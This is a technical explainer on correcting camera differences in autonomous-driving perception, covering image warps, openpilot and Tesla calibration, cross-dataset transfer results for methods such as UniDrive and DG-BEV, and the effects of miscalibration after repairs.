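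Kuang and colleagues object that cylindrical and spherical warps destroy the 3D structure of the scene. This seems too strong for a single camera that stays in place, since the warp gives every ray a new pixel and a network can learn the new pattern. The objection applies when a method projects images from several cameras onto one cylinder around the vehicle. Because the cameras are in different places, the method has to assume a distance at which their rays hit the cylinder. If that distance is 20 m and a camera is half a metre to the side of the cylinder's axis, an object 5 m ahead appears about 4.3° from its true direction, and one 50 m ahead appears about 0.9° off on the other side.

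### Reprojection with estimated depth

Software can also estimate the depth of every pixel and use it in the full formula, instead of assuming a surface. This handles any change of position and tolerates depth errors fairly well. If the virtual camera is half a metre higher and an object 10 m away is estimated to be 11 m away, the warp moves the object by 45 pixels in the image instead of 50. This 5-pixel error is the same for points at any height above the road, whereas the road warp left an error of 33 pixels for a point one metre up.

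An error of this size is realistic. Zuo, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a network, DVGT, on five driving datasets to estimate a 3D position for every pixel. Its average relative distance error ranged from 5% on OpenScene to 15% on DDAD, while an earlier driving model, Driv3R, averaged 16% to 19%. Speed could be a problem, because DVGT took about four seconds to process 16 successive sets of images from eight cameras. That is about a quarter of a second per set, during which a vehicle moving at 20 m/s travels 5 m.

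Average errors don't show how bad the worst cases are, though. Zuo and colleagues used a general-purpose depth model to produce training labels and had to filter out its failures. The model sometimes classified large plain surfaces, such as truck trailers, as sky and assigned varying depths to flat billboards. Motion blur and poor exposure also caused errors. If a reprojection treated a trailer 10 m away as sky, the trailer would stay in place while the road around it moved by up to 50 pixels, and the image would tear along the trailer's edges.

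Relying on estimated depth for the warp is also circular, because depth networks themselves get distances wrong when the camera changes, which is the failure the warp should correct. If a raised camera makes everything seem 25% too near, the warp shifts an object at 10 m by 67 pixels instead of 50. The depth estimate therefore has to come from a network that is accurate with the new camera, and anyone who has such a network could use its distances directly.

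Kuang and colleagues build their scenes from lidar recordings rather than from estimated depth, and they reconstruct hidden parts of objects and the cameras' blind area separately. They use these scenes only to create training images. When the detector runs, it receives the unmodified camera images.

### openpilot, step by step

comma's driver-assistance software, openpilot, is open source, so its preprocessing can serve as a worked example. The software first estimates the device's mounting angles from the camera's own motion. A car on a straight road moves in the direction it points. If the camera appears to move 2 cm to the left for every metre forward, it must be pointing about 1.1° to the right of the direction of travel. For a motion $(T_x, T_y, T_z)$ along the camera's axes, the two angles are

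$$\text{yaw}=\arctan\frac{T_x}{T_z},\qquad \text{pitch}=\arctan\frac{T_y}{T_z}$$

apart from the choice of sign. According to comma's *selfdrive.locationd package* documentation, the calibration process receives the camera's movement and rotation along with the uncertainty of the movement. Its tests check that it rejects data from low speeds and from turns, and estimates that are too uncertain.

Turns are excluded because a camera ahead of the rear axle also moves sideways in a bend. At 10 m/s in a bend with a radius of 100 m, a camera 1.6 m ahead of the axle moves sideways at 0.16 m/s, which would look like a yaw error of 0.9°.

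A related method uses the vanishing point, where parallel lane lines meet in the image. On a straight road, this point lies in the direction of travel, so its offset from the principal point gives the same two angles. In a simulation from *Extrinsic Camera Calibration*, a textbook chapter on this method, the car leaves the middle of the lane, then returns once it has gathered enough data.

With the angles known, openpilot builds the rotation homography. It runs the formula backwards, from the network's image to the camera's:

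$$x_{\text{camera}} \sim K R K_m^{-1}x_{\text{model}}$$

$K_m$ belongs to the virtual camera, which comma calls the model frame. In one published version of the code, the frame is 512 × 256 pixels with a focal length of 910 pixels, so it spans 31° horizontally. The horizon is 48 pixels from the top, so the frame covers 3° above the horizon and 13° below it. A second frame of the same size has half the focal length and spans 59° horizontally.

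If the real camera has a focal length of 2,000 pixels and points 2° down, the model frame's horizon comes from a row 70 pixels above the camera's principal point, and the full frame covers a region of the camera's image about 1,125 pixels wide. The warp therefore gives the network a level, forward-facing view at the same scale in every installation, even if a new generation of the device has a different camera.

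The warp leaves several differences uncorrected. openpilot assumes that roll is zero and doesn't correct for it. This should rarely matter much. A 1° roll moves a car in the next lane, 3.5 m to the side and 50 m ahead, by about one pixel vertically in the narrow frame. For a camera 1.3 m above the road, that shift changes the distance calculated from the image row where the car meets the road by about 5%. The warp also cannot remove lens distortion, because it is a single 3×3 matrix.

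The larger omission is that the warp does not correct for camera position. The function that computes the matrix takes the mounting angles and the intrinsics but no height or sideways offset, and it drops the translation column from the model frame's projection. The network therefore receives a higher view in a van than in a small car and must handle the difference itself. For sideways position, comma relies on the installer, asking in the setup guide for its *comma four* device for a horizontally centred mount, "otherwise it will not properly center in the lane". Software could correct a sideways offset exactly if it had the value, because shifting the only viewpoint sideways is equivalent to shifting the planned path.

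NVIDIA's DriveWorks, a software kit for carmakers, estimates more of the camera's mounting while the car is driving, including roll and height. According to its documentation, relying on factory calibration alone is unrealistic for lane keeping because pitch and yaw must be so accurate. Warping the image to correct for camera height is still inexact when the height is known, but a network or a later distance calculation can use the height.

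### Tesla's common virtual camera

At its AI Day in 2021, Tesla described a similar correction for eight cameras at once. Andrej Karpathy, who led the company's Autopilot vision team, said that all its cars were "slightly cockeyed" in different ways, according to the transcript *Tesla AI day 2021*. The summary *Tesla AI Day* (2021) gives the door-pillar cameras as an example of calibration that varies from car to car.

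Tesla's network needed the cameras' calibration to combine their images into a top-down representation. One option was to feed the calibration values into the network through a few extra layers. Karpathy said the team got much better results by first converting each image to a common virtual camera, in a rectification layer controlled by the calibration. He gave no figures for the improvement.

As evidence, he showed averages of many images from the rear-facing side cameras. The average was blurred without rectification, but with it a mirror became sharp. This is good evidence that rectification corrects small differences in angle, but it is little evidence that it can correct for moving the cameras to another vehicle. The cameras in those images must have been in almost the same place on every car. If the mirror was half a metre from the camera, a 5 mm difference in camera position would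 have shifted it by 10 pixels at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, and the average would have stayed blurred.

A patent filing, *Vision-based machine learning model for autonomous driving with adjustable virtual camera*, extends the idea to different vehicle models that run the same network. TeslaMagz's *Tesla plans to cure the self driving blind spot* names Tesla as the applicant for a filing on the same subject, published in May 2026. The patent text gives an affine transformation as an example of rectification. It can shift, scale, turn and shear an image but cannot change its perspective, so it only approximates a rotation of the camera. For a tilt of 1° and a focal length of 1,000 pixels, correcting the tilt with a plain shift of the image leaves an error of about 3 pixels at a point 400 pixels from the centre.

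For changes in camera height, the patent converts the view inside the network instead of in the image. One branch, for pedestrians and other vulnerable road users, projects image features into the view of a virtual camera at a height of 1 to 2 m. It assumes two depths along each ray, for example 5 m and 50 m. A pedestrian 15 m away matches neither, so later layers have to resolve the ambiguity. The branch for vehicles uses a virtual camera 15 to 20 m above the car and learns the projection in training, so the network again has to learn to handle depth.

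### Which corrections are exact?

Zuo and colleagues argue that projection into a shared virtual camera works less well as camera parameters vary more widely. The formulas support this for position, where the error grows in proportion to the distance between the real and virtual cameras. For lenses and angles, a larger difference reduces the field of view or detail, but the remaining pixels are still in the right place.

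| Change | Correction | Exactness | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lens distortion | Undistort | Exact for recorded rays | Sharpness where the warp stretches the edges |
| Focal length, image size or principal point | Resize and crop, $K'K^{-1}$ | Exact for rays that both cameras capture | Detail when enlarging; edges when cropping; empty borders when shrinking |
| Pitch, yaw or roll | Rotation homography, $K'RK^{-1}$ | Exact at every distance | Empty borders, large ones for large angles |
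| Very wide view | Cylindrical or spherical image | Exact for one camera; approximate for several on one surface | Straight lines become curves |
| Camera height | Road-plane homography | Exact only on a flat road; error $fh(H'-H)/(HZ)$ above it | Correct shape of objects; surfaces hidden from the real camera |
| Whole rig moved forward or sideways | Keep the images and shift the coordinates | Exact if all cameras move together | Nothing in the image |
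| Cameras moved relative to one another | Reprojection with estimated depth | As good as the depth estimate | Hidden surfaces; tears where the depth is wrong |
| Fewer cameras or blind gaps | None | – | Everything in the gap |

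## How much of the loss does geometric normalisation recover?

On real datasets, published methods recover between about a sixth and three quarters of the accuracy a detector loses when it moves to another dataset's cameras. In a simulator where only the cameras change, one method recovers about nine tenths. Some of these methods convert the image before the network receives it, while others instead convert the distance the network predicts.

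### Converting the image

*UniDrive* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) converts the images from every rig to one shared set of virtual cameras, then passes the result to an ordinary detector. For each virtual pixel, the software finds where the ray meets an assumed flat road. If the ray doesn't meet the road within a set distance $D_0$, the software uses the point on the ray exactly $D_0$ away instead. It then takes the colour from where that point would appear in a real camera's image, blending the colours if several cameras cover it. (Li and colleagues call the surface at $D_0$ cylindrical, but their formula fixes the distance from the camera's centre in every direction, which makes it a sphere.)

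The sphere limits the worst errors of the road-plane warp. In the earlier example, with a real camera at 1.5 m and a virtual one at 2.0 m, the road warp misplaced a traffic light 5 m up and 10 m away by 167 pixels. If $D_0$ were 30 m, that error would fall to 33 pixels, and the error for a light 50 m away would fall from 33 pixels to 7. The sphere doesn't reduce the error for nearby cars. The ray through a point 1 m up on a car 10 m away reaches the road within 30 m, so the software still treats the point as road and misplaces it by 33 pixels.

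The parallax error grows with the distance between the real and virtual cameras, so Li and colleagues search for the virtual rig with the smallest total error. For each corner of each labelled 3D box, they measure the angle between the direction in which the warp puts the corner and the direction in which the virtual camera should see it. They multiply this angle by the corner's distance, so that one degree counts five times as much at 50 m as at 10 m, and add up the results over all boxes and all real rigs. The search draws candidate rigs at random, keeps the best, draws new candidates around them and repeats.

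This search needs the calibration of every rig in advance. If it included all the test rigs, as the formula suggests, the virtual cameras already suited the geometry of those rigs, even though the detector had never seen their images. A carmaker that knows its model range could do the same, but a vehicle added later might require a new virtual rig and more training.

Li and colleagues drove the same CARLA routes with eight rigs and recorded 20,000 frames with each. They trained the camera version of BEVFusion on one rig at a time. The table gives mAP in per cent, first without and then with UniDrive. Rig names give the number of cameras and the field of view, and "a" and "b" mark two placements of the same cameras. Bold marks tests on the training rig.

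| Test rig | Trained on 5 × 70° + 110° | Trained on 6 × 60° | Trained on 6 × 80° a | Trained on 6 × 80° b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 95° | 4.9 / 60.1 | 3.8 / 58.9 | 3.8 / 55.9 | 3.5 / 53.6 |
| 5 × 75° | 7.2 / 66.7 | 3.4 / 62.2 | 30.4 / 65.2 | 29.6 / 62.7 |
| 6 × 80° a | 8.5 / 69.4 | 0.6 / 64.4 | **66.7 / 69.4** | 63.2 / 64.5 |
| 6 × 80° b | 6.9 / 65.8 | 0.4 / 65.7 | 63.3 / 66.2 | **69.1 / 63.1** |
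| 6 × 70° | 67.5 / 68.4 | 8.1 / 65.0 | 16.4 / 68.9 | 16.1 / 62.5 |
| 6 × 60° | 9.2 / 63.1 | **69.3 / 64.6** | 1.8 / 59.6 | 1.7 / 62.6 |
| 5 × 70° + 110° | **63.9 / 68.8** | 4.6 / 63.6 | 9.2 / 63.7 | 8.9 / 57.9 |
| 8 × 50° | 0.5 / 58.9 | 17.3 / 63.8 | 0.4 / 61.2 | 0.2 / 58.4 |

UniDrive raises the average over the 28 changes of rig from 14.0 to 62.8. The average on the training rigs without UniDrive is 67.3. If that is the ceiling, UniDrive recovers about 92% of the loss.

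Almost all of this gain comes from transfers that change the lens. Without conversion, a detector trained on the first 80° rig scores 30.4 with 75° lenses, 16.4 with 70°, 1.8 with 60° and 0.4 with 50°. Even the 75° lens has a focal length 9% longer than the 80° lens, which makes a car 20 m away appear to be 18.3 m away. In the three transfers where the lenses stay the same or nearly the same (between the two 80° rigs, and from the mixed rig to six 70° cameras), the detector scores above 63 without conversion, and UniDrive adds only one to three points.

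Plain resizing also corrects a change of lens exactly. Li and colleagues did not test resizing and cropping alone, so the table cannot show how much the road and the sphere contribute. A separate test gives some indication, because it varied the camera's height and kept the lens the same. They trained the detector with cameras at 1.6 m and tested it at heights from 1.4 to 2.5 m. Its performance fell by more than 10% without UniDrive and by 3.0% with it. This is encouraging for a correction that is exact only on a flat road, but the test used a simulator, where perfect calibration and smooth roads favour the method.

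The conversion can also reduce accuracy on the original vehicle. mAP falls from 69.1 to 63.1 on the second 80° rig and from 69.3 to 64.6 on the 60° rig. It rises on the other two training rigs, by almost five points on the one with mixed lenses, which UniDrive converts to virtual cameras with identical lenses.

### UniDrive on real images

Kuang and colleagues object that warping loses resolution and distorts the scene, and they tested UniDrive. After training on nuScenes, it reached an NDS* of 0.298 on Waymo and 0.440 on Lyft, compared with 0.178 and 0.296 for direct transfer of BEVDepth and 0.649 and 0.684 for the oracles. If UniDrive also ran with BEVDepth, it closed 25% of the gap between direct transfer and the oracle on Waymo and 37% on Lyft, far less than in the simulator.

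The test does not establish the cause. Kuang and colleagues did not vary the resolution and the warp separately, and they do not describe their virtual rig, which affects the result. Waymo's cameras also sit 0.6 m higher than those of nuScenes, so warping Waymo images involves more parallax than warping Lyft images.

They also tested CDSA, an earlier method that resizes and crops images to match focal length and field of view. This is the closest to a test of plain preprocessing. CDSA scored 0.259 on Waymo and 0.372 on Lyft, closing 17% and 20% of the gap. That is surprisingly little for a geometrically exact correction, but the scores come from one table without details of how the researchers set up either method.

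Zuo and colleagues say that virtual cameras work less well when camera parameters vary widely, but they did not test this. They raise it in one sentence about earlier work, and their main comparisons leave out UniDrive. UniDrive's scores mildly support the objection, since the 95° rig has the lowest score in three of the four columns. But no detector was trained on that rig, so it may simply be harder.

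A third approach changes the training data instead of converting images in the car. *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* re-renders an entire training dataset as the new vehicle's cameras would have recorded it. This improved all the detectors in the study, by a large margin according to the researchers. The rendering doesn't need to be fast because it happens before training, but every new camera rig needs its own training run.

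### Rescaling the predicted distance

The other remedy starts from the observation that a longer focal length makes everything look closer by a known factor. *AeDet* describes it in two steps. The network first predicts a virtual depth, as if all images came from a camera with one standard focal length $f_v$, and the software then converts this to real depth with the camera's actual focal length $f$:

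$$Z = \frac{f}{f_v}\,Z_v$$

In the earlier table, doubling the focal length from 1,000 to 2,000 pixels made a car 50 m away appear 25 m away. If 1,000 pixels is the standard focal length, multiplying that estimate by 2,000/1,000 gives the correct 50 m. In training, the software divides the true distance by the same factor, so the network learns to predict 25 m for such an image.

Wang and colleagues allow for different horizontal and vertical focal lengths by working with the angular size of a pixel:

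$$Z_v=\frac{s}{c}\,Z,\qquad s=\sqrt{\frac{1}{f_x^2}+\frac{1}{f_y^2}}$$

The constant $c$ is the value of $s$ for the standard camera. With $f_x=f_y$, this is the same formula as before.

The conversion moves no pixels, so it causes no blur, cropping or empty border, but it corrects only for focal length. Suppose a network trained on nuScenes runs on Waymo images, with both sets reduced to a width of 704 pixels, which gives focal lengths of 550 and 752 pixels respectively. A car 20 m ahead in a Waymo image looks as large as one at 14.6 m in nuScenes, and multiplying by 752/550 brings the distance back to 20 m. But Waymo's camera is also higher, which lowers the contact row. A distance estimated from that row would be 10.4 m, and the same multiplication raises it only to 14.3 m. How much of this error remains in practice depends on how far the network relies on the contact row.

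Using virtual distances causes a problem for detectors that assign probabilities to a series of distances. A spacing of half a metre in virtual distance becomes a metre in real distance for a lens with twice the focal length, so different cameras fill the BEV grid with different densities of features. *AeDet* deals with this by using a fixed spacing of real distances. The virtual-distance method also needs a network that estimates depth explicitly, which BEVFormer and PETR do not.

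### What DG-BEV, PD-BEV and UDGA-BEV add

Three research groups have built on the virtual focal length, and each combines it with other training measures, so their methods' gains are not due to rescaling alone.

DG-BEV, a method by Wang and colleagues, combines rescaling with two other parts. The first warps training images as if the cameras pointed in slightly different directions. The second is a classifier that predicts the range of the focal length from the image features, while the detector learns features that make this prediction harder. The researchers added the parts one after another to BEVDepth, trained on nuScenes and tested on half of Waymo's validation data. NDS* rose from 0.178 to 0.393 with rescaling, to 0.408 with the warped images and to 0.415 with the classifier. Rescaling thus accounts for about nine tenths of the improvement. Without rescaling, the classifier did not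 help (0.171).

Rescaling matters somewhat less on Lyft, where it raises mAP from 0.112 to 0.242 and the complete method reaches 0.287. Small random pitch changes help more here than on Waymo. Wang and colleagues suggest that these changes partly imitate the difference in camera height.

PD-BEV, the method of Lu and colleagues (called PR-BEV in the published version), checks its features from other viewpoints during training. An extra network estimates heights for the features in the BEV grid and renders where objects would appear to a camera in a randomly chosen position. The method then compares these positions with those of the labelled boxes in the same view. A feature at the wrong distance may look right from the original camera but appear in the wrong place from another. The car does not need the extra network when driving, so the method adds no computing time then.

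When the model was trained on nuScenes and tested on Lyft, these additions raised NDS* from 0.433 to 0.458. Plain BEVDepth scored 0.296, so most of the improvement over it came from something other than the additions, presumably the rescaled depth, which was used both with and without them. Adding unlabelled Lyft images to the training data raised the score to 0.476.

*Unified Domain Generalization and Adaptation for Multi-View 3D Object Detection* (Chang, Lee and colleagues, 2024) addresses camera position more directly. In the paper's own CARLA test, moving the cameras without changing the lens cut mAP by up to 67%. Its method, UDGA-BEV, converts the depth predicted in one camera to the neighbouring camera's viewpoint where the two views overlap, and penalises differences in depth and in the colours of matching pixels. It also compares successive images. The premise is that neighbouring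 cameras differ in much the same way as cameras in different datasets.

The depth constraint raised NDS* for transfer from Lyft to nuScenes from 0.213 to 0.403. Adding colour matching raised it to 0.407, and rotating the training labels raised it to 0.421. Kuang and colleagues count UDGA-BEV among the methods that use a virtual focal length, but these tests don't measure the effect of rescaling separately, so rescaling may account for part of the first increase.

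### The share of the gap closed

Kuang and colleagues compare these methods. Each percentage in the table is the gain over direct transfer divided by the gap between direct transfer and the oracle, a formula from Chang and colleagues. Dashes mark transfers without a score.

| NDS* (share of gap closed) | nuScenes → Waymo | nuScenes → Lyft | Waymo → nuScenes | Lyft → nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
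| Direct transfer | 0.178 | 0.296 | 0.133 | 0.213 |
| Resize and crop (CDSA) | 0.259 (17%) | 0.372 (20%) | – | – |
| UniDrive | 0.298 (25%) | 0.440 (37%) | – | – |
| DG-BEV | 0.415 (50%) | 0.437 (36%) | 0.472 (75%) | 0.374 (43%) |
| PD-BEV | – | 0.458 (42%) | – | 0.344 (35%) |
| UDGA-BEV | 0.459 (60%) | 0.487 (49%) | 0.477 (76%) | 0.421 (56%) |
| Oracle | 0.649 | 0.684 | 0.587 | 0.587 |

The prediction-side methods are clearly ahead on Waymo, where the lenses differ most. On Lyft, UniDrive does as well as DG-BEV. UDGA-BEV improves on DG-BEV by about 0.05 in three of the transfers but by only 0.005 after training on Waymo. That fits its design, because its depth constraint relies on the overlap between neighbouring views, which is only 5° on Waymo.

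The 75% from Waymo to nuScenes is inflated because NDS* also counts size error. Direct transfer gets the sizes of cars badly wrong as well as their positions, and DG-BEV reduces the size error from 0.768 to 0.218. Measured by mAP alone, DG-BEV closes 61% of the gap in this transfer, while its shares in the other three are almost the same as under NDS*.

The figures for DG-BEV, PD-BEV and UDGA-BEV match published results, so the comparison seems to combine separate experiments. This affects the transfer from Lyft to nuScenes most. Wang and colleagues reported an oracle of 0.482 for this transfer, rather than the 0.587 used here, and their figure would raise DG-BEV's share of the loss recovered from 43% to 60%. When Lu and colleagues ran both methods, PD-BEV scored slightly higher than DG-BEV, at 0.344 against 0.331, although it appears to do worse in this comparison. Differences of a few points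 between methods in this column therefore mean little.

### How much of the remainder is due to the cameras?

Even perfect camera correction would not match the oracle, because the oracle has also learned the target dataset's streets, vehicles and labels. Differences in labels alone cause errors. Kuang and colleagues generally merge the cars, trucks, buses, trailers and construction vehicles of nuScenes into one category, while Lyft's category contains only cars. A detector trained on the broad category may report a Lyft truck, and the evaluation counts this as a false alarm even if the position is accurate.

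Orientation errors also remain after transfer from Lyft to nuScenes, where DG-BEV's average is 0.591 radians (34°), compared with 0.147 for the oracle. This difference accounts for about a third of the NDS* that DG-BEV fails to recover. Chang and colleagues attribute the orientation errors in this transfer mainly to different directions in the two datasets' labels, which no camera correction can fix.

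To isolate the effect of the cameras, Kuang and colleagues rendered the nuScenes scenes twice, once with the nuScenes rig and once with Waymo's. They trained a detector on each version and tested both on images from the Waymo rig. The detector trained with the nuScenes rig scored 0.342, and the one trained with the Waymo rig scored 0.554. This gap of 0.212 is about 45% of the 0.471 gap between direct transfer and oracle on the real Waymo data. In mAP, the gap is 0.310, about 60% of the 0.512 gap on the real data.

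Roughly half of the gap between nuScenes and Waymo may therefore be unrelated to cameras. This estimate is uncertain because the two comparisons use different test scenes and the effects may not be additive. It still suggests that DG-BEV and UDGA-BEV, which close 50% and 60% of the whole gap, remove a larger share of the camera effect than that. Running both methods on the re-rendered scenes would have tested this, but that comparison does not include them.

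Training on a small number of labels from the new vehicle can recover more of the loss than any of these corrections. Chang and colleagues added small trainable modules to their detector and trained them on 5% of the target dataset's labels. NDS* reached 0.563 from Lyft to nuScenes and 0.613 from nuScenes to Lyft, closing 94% and 82% of the gap. With 1% of the labels, they closed 84% and 73%. The detector also learns about new streets and labelling habits from these labels, so the improvement does not measure the camera effect alone. The comparison still matters to a carmaker, which could collect and label a small amount of data for each new vehicle model.

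### Tilt and driving

The transfers between public datasets hardly test the correction of camera angles. Most cameras in nuScenes, Lyft and Waymo are close to level, and detectors already account for the direction each camera faces when they place features in the grid. None of the studies compared here tests a rotation warp on its own.

They also test only detection, so they do not show how much normalisation helps a planner. openpilot and Tesla have used image correction on public roads. This shows that a driving network can work with corrected images, but not how much worse it would drive without the correction.

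In Cho and colleagues' closed-loop test, TCP lost almost its entire driving score when the cameras tilted by 10°. Repeating the test with a rotation warp would show how much of that loss the correction recovers.

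## What if the calibration is wrong, or the difference is in the sensor, lens or windscreen?

A rotation warp turns the image by whatever angle the calibration gives, so any calibration error carries over into the corrected image. For a camera 1.5 m above the road with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, a pitch error of only about a sixth of a degree changes the estimated distance to a car 50 m ahead by 10%, if the distance is estimated from the image row where the car meets the road. Even a perfect calibration contains no information about colour, noise or blur.

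### How calibration goes out of date

*Camera calibration for the surround-view system* (2023) attributes gradual camera movement to engine vibration, doors opening and closing, strong wind and bumps in the road. *Cal or No Cal?* (2025), which presents a method for detecting miscalibration between cameras and lidar, adds temperature changes and sensor drift. There are few public measurements of how far cameras move, but a small movement is enough to upset the calibration. If one end of a 6 cm camera bracket shifts by 1 mm, the camera turns by about 1°.

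Cameras can move too quickly for any stored calibration to stay accurate. In *High-Definition 5MP Stereo Vision Sensing for Robotics* (2026), the angles between two cameras mounted 1.2 m apart on a car varied significantly from one frame to the next on a highway. This matters most for triangulation, where an error of 0.1° in the relative yaw of two cameras that far apart changes the estimated distance of an object 50 m away by about 3.6 m.

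Load can tilt the whole car without moving the camera relative to it, so the camera's extrinsics stay correct. For example, if luggage lowers the rear of a car with a 2.6 m wheelbase by 5 cm more than the front, the car tilts by 1.1°. The road then appears on different image rows, and a network that relies on the row where an object meets the road misjudges distance just as if the camera had tilted on its mount.

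Intrinsics change less than extrinsics. *MapLightning* (2026), a method for building road maps from camera images, treats them as generally stable in use. When they are wrong, extrinsic calibration can compensate for part of the error. At a focal length of 1,000 pixels, an error of 17 pixels in the principal point has much the same effect as rotating the camera by 1°, so a false rotation in the extrinsics can largely cancel it. A rotation can't cancel an error in the focal length. If the focal length is 3% too long, every distance calculated from it is also 3% too long.

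### A camera that moved and a file that is wrong

Suppose the front camera is mounted correctly but the calibration file gives a pitch that is 1° off. The images still resemble those used in training, so a detector that estimates depth, such as BEVDepth, can still place the car ahead at 50 m. But it projects that depth along a ray that is 1° too high or too low, which puts the car 0.87 m above or below its true position. This error does little harm, since most such detectors discard height. A 1° yaw error in the file is worse because it moves the car sideways in the grid.

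Now suppose the file was correct until a knock tilted the camera by 1°. The tilt shifts the image, so a detector that relies on the contact row may put the car at 32 m or 120 m, as in the earlier example. BEVFormer uses the file to locate the image features for each grid cell, so a 1° error in either the camera's angle or the file makes the cell at 50 m collect features from about 17 pixels too high or too low.

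If software levels the image using a wrong pitch from the calibration file, it tilts the image from a correctly mounted camera, just as a physically tilted camera would. For a detector that estimates depth, geometric normalisation can therefore turn an otherwise nearly harmless error in the file into a large error in distance.

An outdated calibration file can also help, as it helped Hashimoto and colleagues' planner when all six cameras had moved forward together. That is a special case, because the old file described a consistent rig that the planner had been trained on.

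### Tests with noisy extrinsics

In *NCGR*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) left the nuScenes images unchanged and added errors of up to 10 cm and between 3° and 15° per axis to the cameras' recorded extrinsics. In one version, they drew a new random error for each sample. In the other, they gave each camera one fixed error, at the limit on every axis.

They compared three detectors. CAPE describes positions relative to each camera instead of the vehicle, so it depends less on exact extrinsics. NCGR adds to BEVFormer a small network that shifts the points where BEVFormer samples the image. The table gives the full nuScenes detection score (NDS) when five of the six cameras are miscalibrated. This score also counts errors in velocity and attributes. The first value is for random calibration errors and the second for fixed ones.

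| Rotation limit per axis | BEVFormer | CAPE | NCGR |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.520 |
| 3° | 0.472 / 0.418 | 0.497 / 0.457 | 0.490 / 0.436 |
| 6° | 0.401 / 0.328 | 0.436 / 0.382 | 0.446 / 0.392 |
| 9° | 0.341 / 0.254 | 0.391 / 0.336 | 0.424 / 0.375 |
| 12° | 0.302 / 0.230 | 0.356 / 0.305 | 0.409 / 0.354 |
| 15° | 0.280 / 0.241 | 0.332 / 0.287 | 0.397 / 0.337 |

Fixed errors lower the scores more, mainly because they are larger. A random error of up to 6° averages 3° per axis, and it lowers BEVFormer's scores about as much as a fixed error of 3°. At the 3° limit, fixed errors raise BEVFormer's average position error to 0.99 m, compared with 0.78 m for random ones. Random errors, however, harm its velocity estimates more, presumably because objects seem to jump between frames.

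NCGR's lead at large errors probably comes more from its training than from its correction. It trained with errors of up to 15°, while the other two detectors used their standard training. When Pan and colleagues switched the correction off at 15°, NCGR's score fell from 0.397 to 0.343, still well above BEVFormer's 0.280. The correction also removes little of the geometric error. Even in the layer where it worked best, the average distance between the sampled point and the correct one fell only from 255 to 244 pixels.

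At 3°, CAPE performs best of the three. That is the smallest error tested, but it is still large for a camera that a factory or workshop has just calibrated, so the table doesn't show how much an error of half a degree would reduce performance.

*M3CAD* (2025), a benchmark for vehicles that share sensor data, used much smaller intrinsic errors, 2 pixels in focal length and 1 pixel in the principal point, together with noise in the cameras' extrinsics. These errors reduced detection accuracy slightly more than errors in the vehicle's own position did. The planner's L2 error rose to only 0.39 m, which *M3CAD* takes as a sign of robustness. But a planner can reach a low L2 error without using its cameras much, as AD-MLP showed.

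Map-building networks can be very sensitive to errors in the extrinsics. In *MapLightning*'s comparison on nuScenes, a network that projects image features into the BEV grid scored 26.7% mAP with correct extrinsics, 12.8% with the largest rotation errors tested and 7.5% with the largest position errors. *MapLightning* stayed at 35.3% throughout because it doesn't use extrinsics. However, the test did not move any cameras. A network without extrinsics has to learn its rig's geometry from the training images, so moving a camera could still make it less accurate.

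The direction of an error can matter too. *RECO* (2026) tested detectors for roadside cameras with equal shifts in both directions. Yaw errors to the left and right had about the same effect, but the effect of height errors depended on their sign. In the contact-row formula, too, lowering a 1.5 m camera by half a metre causes twice the percentage error of raising it by the same amount.

None of these scores translates directly into driving performance. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared how strongly camera disturbances affected a network's output with how the system then drove in real runs, and found the two only loosely related. One disturbance affected the output most at intensity 4 but caused failures only at intensity 5. In some successful runs, the vehicle still steered unstably or strayed far from the intended path.

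### Estimating calibration while driving

Calibration can use the camera's own motion, as in openpilot, or the vanishing point of the lane lines. Both methods give only pitch and yaw, and both depend on the shape of the road. On a bend with a radius of 500 m, the lane lines 20 m ahead run 2.3° off the vehicle's direction. If the road ahead climbs at a gradient 2 percentage points higher than the road under the car, the vanishing point moves by 1.1°.

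*Click-Calib* (2025) reviews several such methods for surround-view cameras. One aligns the lane markings in neighbouring cameras' images, but still assumes that the markings are parallel. Another builds a 3D map from the camera images and then finds the camera positions that best match the vehicle's measured motion (odometry). According to the review, these methods either need additional information such as odometry or work only in particular situations, for example on a straight road with clear markings.

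The road surface can supply the missing roll and height. *Galibr* (2024), a calibration method for cameras and lidar, tracks points on the ground through successive images, reconstructs their 3D positions and fits a plane to them. It uses RANSAC, an algorithm that fits planes to many small random samples of the points and keeps the plane that matches the most points overall. The direction perpendicular to the plane gives the camera's pitch and roll, and the distance to the plane gives its height. A single moving camera cannot determine scale, so calculating the height in metres also requires the distance driven, for instance from wheel sensors. The method needs flat ground, so *Galibr* checks that the camera is moving parallel to the plane.

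A camera's lengthwise position is harder to find, because it has no effect on how the camera moves on a straight road and only a tiny effect in a bend. In a bend with a radius of 100 m, moving the camera 10 cm forward or back looks the same as a yaw error of 0.06°.

Image measurements are rarely the main source of error in these methods. *Camera calibration for the surround-view system* reports locating lane markings to within a fraction of a pixel, and at a focal length of 1,000 pixels, one pixel is only 0.06°. Bends, slopes and the car's pitching cause much larger errors. Averaging over a long drive reduces them, but the software then takes longer to detect that a camera has been knocked. A separate check such as *Cal or No Cal?* can trigger a recalibration sooner. Although its detector was trained only on extrinsic errors, it also detected errors of 3% to 20% in the intrinsics.

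### After a repair

A new windscreen can come with a new camera bracket, and technicians must remove and refit the camera. I-CAR's *Even One Degree Can Cause ADAS Failure* (2017) describes tests by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, in which a Honda had driver-assistance problems because the camera bracket on its replacement windscreen was 1° out of line. FenderBender's *IIHS Research Shows Risk of Uncalibrated ADAS Tech* (2018) reports that a misaligned camera on a Honda Civic affected its lane-departure warning and automatic braking. These systems are older and simpler than end-to-end planners, but they show that an error of about 1° can matter on a production car.

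IIHS later surveyed nearly 500 owners who had had such systems repaired. *Consumer experiences with crash avoidance feature repairs* (Mueller, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024) covers front crash prevention (359 responses), blind-spot detection (317) and driver-assistance cameras (348), with many owners answering for more than one system. CarBuzz's *Damaged Driver-Assistance Features Often Don't Work Properly After A Repair* reports that two-thirds of owners whose repair included a new windscreen had problems afterwards, compared with almost three-quarters of those whose repair followed crash damage and fewer than half of those who had other repairs.

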